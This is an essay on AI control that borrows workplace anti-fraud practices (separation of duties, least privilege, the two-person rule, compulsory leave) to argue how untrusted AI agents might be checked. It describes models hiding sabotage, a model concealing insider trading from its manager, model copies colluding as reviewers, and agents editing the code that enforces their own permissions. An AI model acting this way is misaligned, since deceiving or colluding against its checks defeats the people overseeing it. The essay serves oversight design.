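# Workplace surveillance and anti-sabotage practices as precedents for controlling untrusted AI workers

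## What were employers guarding against, and why are AI agents compared with employees?

Workplace control is a loose term for the ways employers keep their own workers from harming them. Some are so ordinary that few people think of them as safeguards, such as requiring a second signature on a large cheque, recording every sale in a till, or giving only the foreman a key to the storeroom. Others are used by banks, weapons sites and intelligence services. All of them were developed through experience with human workers. Security specialists and AI researchers have begun to ask how much of that experience applies to AI systems, now that companies and governments give them long tasks.

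An insider is a person or AI system that could misuse the legitimate access an organisation has given it. For example, Robert Hanssen, a senior official of the US Federal Bureau of Investigation, had access to counterintelligence files through his job and passed secrets from them to Moscow. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) uses the word more narrowly, for somebody who betrays the trust that came with the access. The wider sense is better for designing safeguards, because an employer has to put them in place before anyone knows who will betray that trust.

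The harm takes several forms. Shirking means doing less or worse work than agreed while appearing to comply, as when a night watchman fills in the patrol log without patrolling. Theft is taking the employer's money, goods or information, as when a cashier cancels a sale after the customer has left and pockets the cash. Sabotage is deliberate damage by an insider to the employer's product, equipment, data or purposes. Terry Childs, the principal network engineer for the city of San Francisco, denied the city administrative control over parts of its own network, although the network kept running. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), a memorandum from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, lists his case alongside Hanssen's.

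All of this stems from what economists call the principal-agent problem. A principal delegates work to an agent but cannot see everything the agent does, and the agent may want something different. Either condition alone would do little damage. An owner who could see every minute of the working day could pay for exactly the effort put in, and an owner would not need to watch a worker who wanted just what the owner wanted.

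Judging workers by results only partly helps, because results depend on luck as well as effort. A salesman with no orders may have been idle or may have had a bad territory, and a manager who cannot tell which will sometimes punish diligent workers and reward lazy ones. Specialists are even harder to judge, because firms hire them for knowledge the manager lacks, and they can use that knowledge to pass off a convenient choice as a technical necessity.

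Surveillance also costs money, so an employer has reason to stop adding guards and auditors once the next one would cost more than the losses it prevents. This is why shops budget for some petty theft. The policy is sensible when losses are small and frequent, but it is a poor guide when a single act could ruin the organisation, because the employer may not have had enough small losses to learn how much protection is needed.

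### Three kinds of worker

How much protection is enough also depends on the kind of worker. A careless worker causes harm unintentionally, for example by sending a file to the wrong address or skipping a backup. Checklists, training and review by a second person work well here because the careless worker is not trying to get past them and often welcomes the help.

The opportunist misbehaves when the expected gain exceeds the expected cost. If G is the gain from the act, p the probability of getting caught and L the loss that follows, the opportunist acts when

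G > p × L.

Suppose a clerk could steal $500 but would lose a job worth $20,000 to them if caught. The theft pays only if the chance of detection is below 2.5%. To deter it, the employer can leave less cash in the drawer, audit more often, or make the job more valuable to the clerk. The employer doesn't need to know which clerks are tempted, and modest changes can be enough.

A committed adversary wants to cause a particular harm and plans around the safeguards. An example is an engineer who takes a job on behalf of a foreign intelligence service to plant a flaw in a design. The engineer may work impeccably for years, learn when audits happen, and wait for an opportunity. A somewhat higher chance of detection is more likely to change such an adversary's timing or method than their intention.

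People do not always fit just one of these types. Hanssen sold secrets for money, as an opportunist would, but he also hid his spying for about two decades, which takes the patience of a committed adversary. The distinction is still useful because employers designed most workplace practices for careless workers and opportunists, whom an ordinary business encounters every week. A shop or an insurance office may never employ a committed adversary.

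Known insider cases partly fit this picture. According to Martin and Mercer, most known human insiders became active only after joining, and deliberate infiltration is less common. But capable insiders hide, and the best of them may never be discovered, so the record probably undercounts the insiders that ordinary practice handles worst.

### AI agents as workers

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks of many steps using tools and access rights. At its centre there is usually a language model, a program that has learned from a vast body of text to produce more text. Surrounding software passes the model a task. The model writes out a command, for example to open a file or run a test; the software executes the command and feeds back the result; and the cycle repeats until the task is finished. To work in this way the agent needs much of what a new employee needs: an account, credentials,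 and permission to change things. (The economists' "agent" is anyone who acts on another's behalf. An AI agent is an agent in that sense too.)

In software, AI agents already do much of the work that employees used to do. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, first filed the prospectus for its stock-market listing in October 2026. In the updated version, the company said that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September, as Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) reported. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August, according to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development that month, though it was not fully autonomous in any part of the work that the company measured.

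The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, which draws on data up to early 2026, described industries other than software development as only beginning to try agents. The comparison between agents and employees is therefore least hypothetical for programmers.

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals that differ from those its developer or deployer intended. Developers do not write a language model's goals directly. They train the model by reinforcing some outputs over others, and then have to infer from its behaviour what the training produced. An agent that deletes the wrong folder because it misread a file name has made a mistake, like the careless worker. It is misaligned if it deletes the folder to serve an aim that nobody meant it to have. Researchers have observed models sabotaging tasks and concealing the sabotage under test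 conditions, but Pistillo and colleagues caution that models will not necessarily behave this way once deployed. The tests also do not establish whether a misaligned agent in ordinary use would behave more like an opportunist or a committed adversary. The difference matters because the usual workplace safeguards work much better against opportunists.

### How far the comparison goes

The comparison between AI agents and employees starts with the access both are given. Martin, a former head of the British government's protective security agency, and Mercer, a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute, point out that their definition of an insider still works if "person" is replaced with "entity". A company that opens its books to an agent is trusting it as it would trust an accountant. With the accountant's permissions, the agent could do the same kinds of harm, such as leaking the figures,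 falsifying them or diverting a payment. Pistillo and colleagues, writing about AI models on classified government networks, call the resulting risk "functionally indistinguishable" from the one that human staff pose.

There is a further argument, which seems to me to be the stronger one, and it concerns ignorance.

Employers have never been able to read their workers' minds, so the methods of personnel security, the discipline of managing the risk from trusted staff, assume that they can't. RUSI's *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, an earlier commentary by Martin and Mercer, observes that nobody can explain an AI system's behaviour directly from its code, and that human behaviour is just as hard to explain. An organisation that cannot see inside its AI agents could therefore use some similar methods.

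The comparison calls for caution because similar conduct can have quite different causes. Martin and Mercer discuss an experiment in which a language model, playing a stock trader, received an inside tip, traded on it, and hid the real reason from its manager. In a human trader, this would suggest greed and a guilty conscience. Martin and Mercer suggest a more mundane explanation for the model. Its instructions indicated that management disapproved of insider trading, but it did not conclude, as most people would, that it should do what management wants. Whether or not they are right about this case, a security officer who looks for greed in an AI agent could be looking for a motive it doesn't have.

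This is the danger of anthropomorphism, or ascribing human characteristics to things that are not human. Managers constantly judge employees by such characteristics, mostly without noticing. For example, they worry about an employee who has run up debts or turned sullen after missing a promotion. An AI agent has no debts, and a polite message from it shows little more than that it can write one. Martin and Mercer still think the right kind of anthropomorphism can suggest hypotheses, which someone then has to check.

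Other differences make agents less of a threat than employees in some ways and more of one in others. Most agents have little ability to act on physical objects, so they cannot empty a till or jam a machine unless a control system gives them the means. But an agent can take in far more information than a person can, and its training data may include every published insider case. Martin and Mercer also acknowledge that many established personnel security practices have only a limited basis in empirical evidence, and applying those practices to software does not strengthen that evidence.

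Both cases have merit, but they apply to different safeguards. A locked storeroom keeps out thieves and careless workers, and would keep out a faulty robot, because a lock restricts access regardless of motive. The threat of dismissal works only on someone who minds being dismissed. Similar access and similar harms are therefore a good reason to restrict AI agents' access as employers restrict employees', but hardly any reason to rely on threats of dismissal.

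### Four facts about human workers

The comparison therefore has to be made one practice at a time. Each practice relied on some fact about human workers, often one so obvious that nobody wrote it down, and the question is whether that fact also holds for AI agents. Where it doesn't, an organisation may follow the practice exactly and get no protection from it. Four such facts matter most.

Most workers are at least fairly loyal. A bank that requires two clerks to open the vault assumes that nearly every pair will include someone honest, and a firm that invites staff to report suspicious colleagues assumes that most of them will want to. Long experience with people supports these assumptions. But a new AI model may have been in use for only a few months, and its good conduct in that time is evidence of how it behaves in the situations it has met so far. Martin and Mercer add that a long run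 of accurate answers could make a single, very damaging lie easier to miss.

A worker also has wages, a reputation and, in serious cases, liberty to lose, and this potential loss is the L in the opportunist's calculation. If L is zero, p × L is zero however good the detection is, and the prospect of getting caught deters nobody. Martin and Mercer consider it unclear whether anyone could hold an AI system accountable in a meaningful sense, and they find no agreement on who should be responsible for it in the meantime.

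Checks on employees also benefit from a checker who understands the work. A foreman who has run a lathe knows roughly how long a part should take and what a botched one looks like. Volume alone can reduce this advantage. Europa Press reported that the average daily amount of code contributed per engineer at Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026 was more than 45 times the 2024 figure. An engineer would need more than 45 times as many hours to read all of it as closely as before, and might still not understand it.

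Finally, human workers differ from one another, and dividing a job between two people, perhaps the most familiar safeguard, relies heavily on those differences. Two bank clerks have different scruples and different debts, and one who wants to rob the bank has to approach the other, who may refuse and report it. But a company can run thousands of AI agents from a single model. Because these copies share the same training, whatever leads one astray in a given situation is likely to lead the others astray too.

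## How does splitting a task between people stop one of them from cheating?

Theft from an employer usually involves both taking something and making the books look as if nothing is missing. Separation of duties means dividing a transaction so that no single worker can both commit and conceal a wrong. Splitting the work in other ways doesn't give the employer this protection. If two clerks each run the same till for half the day, either could still take cash and alter the record of sales.

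### One purchase from request to payment

Suppose a nurse asks for ten $1,000 laptops for a hospital ward. The ward manager agrees that the ward needs them and approves the order. When the laptops arrive, a storekeeper counts them and signs the delivery note. A bookkeeper checks that the order, the delivery note and the supplier's invoice agree, and records that the hospital owes $10,000. A cashier sends the money. At the end of the month, someone who took no part in these steps compares the books with the bank statement and the laptops on the shelf.

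The purchase involves four duties. Authorisation is deciding that the purchase may go ahead. Custody is holding the assets, as the storekeeper holds the laptops and the cashier holds the money. Record-keeping is writing down what happened, and reconciliation is comparing that record with independent evidence. The nurse has none of these duties. UCLA's *Segregation of Duties (Preventive & Detective)*, the university's guidance for its own departments, also separates requesting a purchase from approving it.

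Anyone in this chain could do some damage alone, but someone else's work would normally expose it. If the storekeeper takes a laptop home, there will be nine laptops on the shelf when the books show ten. A person who holds two of the duties can commit a fraud that the remaining two may not catch.

| Duties held by one person | A fraud that becomes possible |
|---|---|
| Authorisation and custody | Approves the scrapping of two working laptops, then removes and sells them. The bookkeeper records a properly approved disposal. |
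| Authorisation and record-keeping | Adds an invented supplier to the accounts and approves its invoices for "training", which leaves nothing on a shelf to count. |
| Authorisation and reconciliation | Approves an inflated price in return for a bribe, then passes over the overspending in the monthly review. |
| Custody and record-keeping | Takes two laptops and deletes them from the equipment register, so that the later count agrees with the books. |
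| Custody and reconciliation | Takes two laptops and reports at the end of the month that all ten were there. |
| Record-keeping and reconciliation | Replaces the supplier's bank details with their own and certifies that the month's payments were correct. This lasts until the supplier complains. |

New Zealand's fraud prosecutor, the Serious Fraud Office, gives similar warnings in *Segregation of duties*. It lists fake vendors among the risks of leaving several functions with one person, and says employees who order goods should not be able to confirm their delivery.

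Real cases are often cruder than the ones in the table. Tammy Thomas, a forensic accountant, described two in *Journal of Accountancy*'s "Lessons in internal control lapses from major fraud cases" (2026). A US State Department employee who could create, approve and sign cheques embezzled more than $650,000. A woman who ran the payroll, handled expense claims and kept the books at a housing charity took almost $700,000 over ten years. Thomas thinks dividing the duties would have prevented the second fraud and might have prevented the first.

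GAO's *Federal Internal Control Standards* (2025), which the audit office of the US Congress writes for federal agencies, acknowledges that employees can collude, so separating their duties cannot absolutely prevent fraud. Small offices may also have too few people to separate the duties, as when three people must cover four of them. UCLA's solution is to have a supervisor review the combined work in detail.

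### From ledgers to law

Double-entry bookkeeping gave merchants some of this protection long before they thought of it as a control. Luca Pacioli described the method in print in 1494. The clerk enters every transaction twice, so when the hospital buys its laptops, equipment goes up by $10,000 and cash goes down by the same amount. If the totals disagree, somebody has made a mistake. But two matching false entries also balance, so owners brought in auditors to compare the ledger with the cash in the box. By the late nineteenth century, auditors used the term "internal check" for an employer's arrangement of work in which each clerk's entries tested another's. An auditor who found a good system of this kind could examine fewer entries.

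In the United States such controls became a legal duty in 1977, when Congress passed the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act after investigators found companies paying bribes abroad with money that their books did not show. The Act requires every US-traded company to maintain controls that give "reasonable assurance" about its transactions, according to *A Layperson’s Guide to Internal Control Over Financial Reporting (ICFR)* from the PCAOB, which oversees company auditors. Management must authorise transactions, the company must record them, and nobody may have access to assets without management's authority. The company must also compare its records with the actual assets at reasonable intervals. These are the hospital's four duties, although the Act lets companies decide who holds each.

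Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404 requires managers to report every year on how effective their controls over financial reporting are, and gives the outside auditor a part in evaluating those controls. A company can have a weakness to report even if nobody has stolen anything, because the assessment covers what an employee could do. An employer can find that out without knowing anything about the employee's character.

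### Least privilege and approved procedures

Once organisations moved their records onto shared computers, they could no longer keep clerks out by locking up a ledger. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles for protecting information on such computers. One is least privilege, which means giving a worker or program only the access its present task needs. In the paper's airline example, a reservation agent can make and cancel bookings for people whose names the agent can supply, but cannot print the passenger list, so a police request for the list has to go to the right level of management.

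Saltzer and Schroeder justified least privilege mainly as protection against accidents, because a program with few rights does little damage when it goes wrong. Least privilege also leaves investigators fewer programs to examine if someone misuses a right.

They also recommended separation of privilege, an idea they credited to the computer scientist Roger Needham. A lock that needs two keys is safer than one that needs a single key, because the owner can give the keys to different people or programs, so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it. Banks use the same arrangement for safe-deposit boxes. For this to work, the computer has to check every request for access and refuse whatever nobody has expressly allowed.

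Permissions that change are much harder to manage than fixed ones. Saltzer and Schroeder gave the example of finding out whether a user called O'Hara could access a certain file. Checking the file's access list for O'Hara's name is not enough, because O'Hara may be able to change the list, or change who can change it, and so on.

Most early research on computer security served the military, which cared above all about keeping secrets. David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney argued in April 1987, in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*, that a business has at least as much to fear from someone altering an account balance as from someone leaking a secret. They proposed software that would enforce essentially the same rules accountants use.

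Clark and Wilson's central rule is that users can change important data only through approved procedures, or "well-formed transactions", each of which takes the data from one valid state to another. To move $500, a bank clerk has to run the transfer procedure, which subtracts $500 from one account, adds it to the other and writes an entry in a log that nobody can erase. The clerk cannot open the accounts file and type in a new balance. The computer also holds a list of which users may run which procedures on which records. At the hospital, the list would let the bookkeeper run "record invoice" but not "send payment". Nobody is allowed to run a procedure that they certified as sound.

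NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* records that specialists met for three days that October at a college in Massachusetts to discuss the proposal. It has a limitation that auditors already knew from double-entry bookkeeping. Approved procedures keep the ledger consistent, but a clerk can still enter a false invoice for laptops through the correct form and pass every check the computer makes, so someone has to count the laptops.

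### The two-person rule and compulsory leave

Different people can check a purchase one after another, because it takes days and each step leaves papers for the next person to examine. Tampering with a nuclear weapon might take minutes and be impossible to undo, so the second person has to be in the room. The two-person rule requires two authorised people to take part in one sensitive act. Under the U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013), units designate "no-lone zones" where at least two authorised people must be present during any task. It is a violation for a lone person in the zone to have the opportunity to tamper with a weapon, even if they don't touch it.

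Each member of a two-person team must know the task's safety requirements and be able to detect an incorrect act promptly, because a partner who cannot tell tampering from maintenance would not notice the tampering. The guard who controls entry to the zone may not team up with somebody inside it. Two people with only interim certification may not form a team, so a newcomer always works with someone the Air Force has fully vetted. The same instruction applies separation of duties to certain seals that reveal tampering, so the people who install them are not the people who store and account for them.

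People who work under the two-person rule have already been screened. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* describes a security investigation, a medical evaluation, a file review and an interview before anyone takes up nuclear duties, followed by periodic re-evaluation. Experience with such unusually trustworthy pairs is therefore poor evidence of what the rule would achieve with two strangers.

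Banks have a cheaper way to put a second person in an employee's place, which is to require the employee to take leave. In a 1985 letter to a bank, *Two-Week Absence Policy*, the California Department of Business Oversight acknowledged that no state law required two consecutive weeks of leave but considered it sound banking. It reasoned that a large embezzlement usually needs the embezzler's constant presence, because someone has to keep adjusting the records and answering customers who ask about missing money.

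American banking supervisors repeated the advice in December 1996, citing recent trading losses from illegal activities. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Required Absences from Sensitive Positions* (1996) recommends that staff such as traders and those who make wire transfers be absent for at least two weeks, and long enough for all pending transactions to clear. During that time, the bank has to cut off the employee's remote access, and colleagues must not carry out instructions the employee sends them. The Federal Reserve stressed that another employee has to process the absent one's daily work. Otherwise the work waits for the employee's return and nobody else examines it.

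Leave can also help a thief when the person away is the one who checks the thief's work. Thomas pointed out in the Journal of Accountancy interview that fraudsters may wait for the finance chief's holiday, when a less attentive substitute is signing the cheques.

### Barings

Barings, a London merchant bank, collapsed in February 1995 because of trading at its futures subsidiary in Singapore. Nick Leeson had become the subsidiary's general manager and head trader in 1992. Futures are contracts to trade at a fixed price on a later date. Leeson was authorised to buy them on either the Singapore or the Osaka exchange and sell matching ones on the other for slightly more, which is called arbitrage. The two positions cancel each other's risk, so the business was fairly safe as long as both existed. But Leeson was making large one-sided bets on Japanese shares and bonds, and he hid the losses in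 secret accounts.

In a trading firm, the front office makes the deals, and a separate back office processes the paperwork and settles them. The back office should have noticed that half of each supposed pair of trades was missing, but Leeson ran both offices. According to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995), this allowed him to trade without authority and then alter the number and details of his transactions. He had also developed and installed the back-office system, as Tony Shale reported in *Euromoney*.

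Kenneth Clarke, the British finance minister, told Parliament that the losses had passed £20 million by the end of 1993 and £200 million by the end of 1994 (Hansard, 1995). Eight weeks later they stood at £827 million, and closing the remaining positions brought the total to £927 million. The group's recorded capital had been about £350 million.

In August 1994, Barings' internal auditors reviewed the Singapore business and recommended taking the back office away from Leeson, but management did not do it. The Independent, quoting the official inquiry, reported that the head of the Singapore office recognised only in February 1995 that someone else should handle settlements. The Reserve Bank of Australia judged that Barings might have survived the loss if someone had discovered it at the end of 1994, so acting on the audit that autumn could well have saved the bank.

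A trip to London accidentally served as compulsory leave for Leeson and came close to exposing him too. While he was away, the Singapore exchange asked about a shortfall in account 88888, where he was hiding losses. Nobody else at the subsidiary seemed to know anything about the account, according to The Independent's *Bank's report on Barings to slate senior managers*. An exchange official complained in writing. If another employee had been processing Leeson's trades during that trip, the question would have gone to someone with a reason to find the answer.

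Barings made other mistakes besides combining duties. London sent Singapore the money to cover the losses without independently checking the requests or trying to match them to known trades. The bank appeared to be lending clients more than £300 million against about £31 million of collateral, and managers did not ask why. They also accepted remarkable profits from a business they believed carried almost no risk. Questioning any of these things might have uncovered the fraud, so we can't tell from this case how much separating duties achieves by itself. The fraud is still evidence that a deception can last a long time when the deceiver also produces the records that others rely on.

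### Access limits for AI agents

Of these practices, access limits carry over most easily to AI agents, because software outside the agent can enforce them. A separate program can check each of the agent's commands against a list of permissions before executing it. If the agent doesn't have permission to send payments, the command fails. Like the lock on a storeroom, the limit works whatever the agent's motive, so it doesn't depend on any of the four facts about human workers that other safeguards rely on.

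Agents can also work under much tighter limits than people would tolerate. A bookkeeper would not stay long in a job that required a separate request for access to each invoice and withdrew that access minutes later, so employers give staff standing access to everything the job might require. An agent can request new permission for each task with little loss of speed, and the permission can expire when the task ends. This eases a problem raised by Saltzer and Schroeder, who warned that withdrawing someone's access in the middle of their work may badly disrupt it.

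Small offices could benefit as well. An employer with three staff cannot fill four posts, but it can run four agents and give each a different set of permissions. (Whether four copies of one model count as four workers is doubtful.)

An employer could copy compulsory leave cheaply by handing an agent's work to a different model for a fortnight, with no holiday to pay for. The Federal Reserve's conditions would still apply in a new form, because the first agent may have left notes, scheduled jobs or instructions in files that its replacement reads. A replacement that simply follows them is carrying out the absent agent's orders. Leave also works only against wrongdoing that needs upkeep, such as embezzlement, where the thief has to keep hiding the missing money. An agent that has planted a flaw in a program has nothing further to do.

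The two-person rule is harder to copy, because both people must be able to spot a wrong act in time. Suppose an agent issues 200 commands an hour and a human partner needs 30 seconds to understand each one. The partner would need 100 minutes to check each hour of the agent's work, and so could not keep up. An organisation would have to require human approval for only a few commands and decide in advance which ones are dangerous.

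Splitting work generally slows it down, because every handover takes time and the next worker has to learn what the last one already knew. Thomas described accounting staff skipping reconciliations and letting through entries that made no sense because they were short of time and had to close the books. Companies deploy agents largely for their speed, so the pressure to drop a slow approval step will be at least as strong.

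Access is harder to limit in advance when a task is broad. Clark and Wilson's approach suits a bank because a bank can list nearly all its valid transactions beforehand. An agent asked to find out why a hospital's booking system has slowed down may need the logs, the database, the network settings and the program itself, and nobody can say which before it starts. Least privilege still applies, but even the minimum access needed for such a task is extensive.

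Permissions also tend to accumulate. Someone grants an agent an extra one to get past an error message, and nobody remembers to remove it. After a year the agent may hold two duties that its designers had kept apart. The Serious Fraud Office recommends analysing user permissions to find people who can perform several functions that should be separate, and the same search would work for agents. It has to cover indirect access too, because an agent without permission to send payments can still send them if it can edit the program that does so. This is the O'Hara problem again, and it is a serious one in software companies. At Anthropic, where Claude writes most of the code, some of that code could plausibly govern what agents are allowed to do. An agent that wrote the software enforcing its own limits would be in much the same position as Leeson with the back-office system he had built. Clark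 and Wilson's rule about certification suggests having somebody else approve every change to that software.

Even when limits on an agent's access are perfectly enforced, the agent can misuse the access its job requires. An agent that writes software for a hospital must be able to change the hospital's software, and it could use that permission to add a latent defect, a fault that passes inspection and does harm later. The employer would have to find the defect by examining the work, which requires a reviewer who can recognise it and is willing to report it.

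## When do two checkers protect no better than one?

A second reviewer helps only by catching bad acts that the first one misses. Suppose a hospital has two reviewers check its software for hidden faults, and each misses 5% of them. If their misses are unrelated, the second reviewer misses 5% of what got past the first, so only 0.25% of the faults get past both. In practice, the second reviewer is often more likely to miss a fault if the first one missed it. This tendency of two safeguards to fail together because of a shared cause is called correlated failure.

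A correlation, r, measures how strongly the misses go together. It is 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when both reviewers always miss the same faults. If each reviewer misses a bad act with probability p, the probability that both miss it is

p² + r × p(1 − p).

With p at 5%, the results are:

| Correlation between the misses | Share of faults that both reviewers miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% |
| 0.1 | about 0.7% |
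| 0.5 | about 2.6% |
| 1 | 5% |

At a correlation of 1, the hospital pays for a second reviewer who catches nothing the first one misses. Even a correlation of 0.1 nearly triples the number of faults that get through, compared with independent reviewers. The effect is proportionally larger for better reviewers. If each misses only 1% of faults, the same correlation makes faults that both miss about eleven times as common.

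### Collusion

Two checkers can fail together because they collude. The economist Jean Tirole modelled this in 1986 with an owner, a worker and a supervisor. The worker knows whether a job is easy or hard, but the owner doesn't. The supervisor sometimes finds proof of which it is, and can hide that proof but not forge it.

Suppose a mechanic gains $1,000 by passing off an easy repair as a hard one. A supervisor who discovers this can tell the owner or sell silence to the mechanic for anything up to $1,000. The owner could outbid the mechanic by offering the supervisor $1,000 for the proof. The owner could also change the mechanic's pay so that the mechanic gains less by lying, though this usually weakens the rewards for effort. In Tirole's model, the owner's best contract makes honesty worth at least as much to the supervisor as the bribe, so the mechanic never pays one. The owner is still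 worse off than with an incorruptible supervisor, because preventing the bribe costs money.

The mechanic might also pay the supervisor in advance not to look. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds this possibility to Tirole's model and finds that the owner can ignore it if supervision is cheap and likely to turn up information.

Many organisations rely on the four-eyes principle, which requires at least two people to conduct a piece of business. *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schikora, 2011) tested it on 192 people in Munich with a ten-round bribery game. A client could send an official up to 12 units of money, which the experimenter tripled. An official who accepted could keep the money and do nothing, or spend 4 units to do the client a favour worth 16. The favour cost the public 24 units, which came out of other participants'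 earnings or a donation to Doctors Without Borders.

In some sessions, two officials had to decide together. If they disagreed twice, they could exchange messages for a minute, and if they still disagreed, the honest choice prevailed, so either official could block a corrupt deal. Corrupt deals succeeded 25% of the time with a single official, so two equally corruptible officials deciding independently would have let through only about 6%. Instead, 47% of the deals succeeded when each official received as much as a lone official would have, and 42% when they had to split the bribe.

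Schikora argues that a corrupt deal needs trust because neither side can take the other to court. Officials who return the favour keep receiving bribes in later rounds, and pairs were better than individuals at working this out. Pairs did the favour more often than lone officials for large bribes and slightly less often for small ones. But no official in this game could report a colleague, and the chance of being reported is a large part of what makes a second signature risky for a thief.

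Other experiments suggest that a second person can reduce bribery. Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019), in *Do two bribe less than one?*, tested pairs of bribers and found no effect in a single round but lower bribes when the game was repeated. Alysandratos, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *The behavioural foundations of international anti-bribery laws*, studied 2,506 people in nine countries and found substantially less bribery when a monitor might detect, report and penalise it. Unlike Schikora's second official, who shared in the proceeds, a monitor has the task of exposing the deal.

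How the second person is paid also matters when nobody offers a bribe. In *The collaborative roots of corruption* (Weisel and Shalvi, 2015), pairs of people in Germany rolled dice in private. Player A rolled and reported a number. Player B saw the report, then rolled and reported too. If the reported numbers matched, each player received that number in euros, so two sixes earned €6 each. Otherwise they got nothing.

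Honest pairs would roll matching numbers in about 3.3 of 20 rounds, or 16.7%. The 20 pairs reported matches in 81.5% of rounds, and half of the B players reported a match in every round. People who rolled both dice themselves reported matches in 55% of rounds, so having a partner made people lie more. When player B received a flat €1 per round whatever happened, reported matches fell to 8.3 out of 20. The flat payment cost the experimenters €2.80 a round instead of €8.56.

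A smaller experiment in Britain gave similar results, and doubling the stakes made no difference. The lies were undetectable and the sums were small, so the exact rates are weak evidence of how accountants would behave. The comparison between payment schemes is more useful. A firm that pays an inspector a bonus for every delivery that leaves on time gives the inspector the same kind of incentive player B originally had. A fixed salary is better, although B players on a flat payment still reported more than twice as many matches as honest players would have.

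In a survey of workplace frauds, the median loss was $324,000 when three or more people colluded and $55,000 when one person acted alone, though this may be partly because bigger frauds need more people.

A human who wants to collude has to risk approaching a colleague who may be honest. Copies of one AI model share the same weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. If training has given the model a reason to plant a flaw in the hospital's software, a copy reviewing that software may have the same reason to let the flaw pass. The two copies need no bribe or even a message to do this, so Tirole's owner would have no bribe to outbid. Researchers have also observed language models colluding with one another in experiments.

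Weisel and Shalvi's flat payment suggests that an AI reviewer's reward shouldn't depend on its team's output. A developer who trains a reviewing model with rewards for how much work the whole team of agents finishes is rewarding it for approving their work. Scoring the model only on whether its verdicts were right removes that incentive, but doesn't remove a disposition it already shares with the agents it reviews.

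### Inattention

Honest checkers can still miss a bad act because such acts are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a laboratory version of airport baggage screening in which people searched images for a target. When the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, the miss rate quadrupled. Real targets can be even rarer. According to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, about three or four of every 1,000 women screened for breast cancer in North America have it.

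One explanation is that people who seldom find anything start to demand more evidence before they report a find, which psychologists call a criterion shift. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) analysed the experiments on how feedback affects this shift. Habit may also contribute. A person who has answered "nothing there" a hundred times in a row gives that answer faster, sometimes before seeing what is on the screen.

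Training doesn't eliminate the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that it also appears in radiologists and airport security officers, and calls it particularly stubborn. Having two people search together did not improve detection in the experiments reviewed in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. Only one of the seven remedies improved detection, which was to mix in short bursts of work in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right. This also produced more false alarms.

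A second checker may even make the first one less careful. Scott Sagan, a political scientist, made this argument about nuclear plants in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, after the attacks of September 2001 had led to calls for more guards. Each guard may leave the watching to the others, which Sagan called social shirking. Managers who feel safer may take more risks. A larger force is also more likely to include an insider who would help an attacker. If one guard in 1,000 would do so, the chance of having at least one is about 1% in a force of 10 and nearly 10% in a force of 100.

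Bunn, in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, added that a larger force could weaken the guards' belief that they are valued members of a team. He cited interviews and other evidence that this had happened at some American plants. But he pointed out that all these arguments, including his own, show only that a plant should think carefully before hiring more guards, not that more guards would bring no substantial benefit.

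People who supervise AI agents often have a job much like a baggage screener's. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has traditionally asked its user for permission before running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the high approval rate could simply mean that the agent behaves well.

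Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check based on a language model blocked 89% of the same commands, and its performance did not decline over a session.

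These figures also show how little a weak second check adds. The automated check missed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers caught six of those. Using both would have raised the detection rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers added so little mainly because they approved nearly everything. Correlation between the two checks' misses had little effect. If the misses had been independent, about 100 commands would still have got past both checks, compared with the 110 that did.

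Anthropic was arguing for replacing approval requests with the automated check, and the testers were not working on their own projects. Developers whose own databases are at risk may pay more attention, but they would have to do several times better than the testers before their approval was much of a safeguard.

### Shared blind spots

Honest, attentive checkers can still fail together if they misunderstand the same thing. The best-known test of this comes from software engineering. In the 1970s, engineers proposed N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run at once, and the system accepts the majority's answer. They expected it to be very reliable as long as the versions failed independently.

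In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They gave students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, the same specification for an anti-missile program that had to read radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students, who were told not to discuss the project with each other, produced 27 programs. Each program had to pass 200 test cases before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more.

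Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of the cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times as many as would be expected if the programs failed independently, and on two of those cases eight programs failed.

Some shared faults came from the same misunderstanding. For example, the program had to determine whether three points lay on a straight line. One way is to measure the angle at one of the points, which is 180 degrees if that point lies between the other two and zero if it lies at the end. More than one student checked for zero but forgot to check for 180 degrees. Nothing in the specification was wrong, and no student had copied another. They had found the same part of the problem difficult, as other programmers might.

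Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that the programs had been developed casually and that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson's *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* answered that a NASA-led study of 20 programs, developed by a method close to the critics' own, had also found that failures were not independent.

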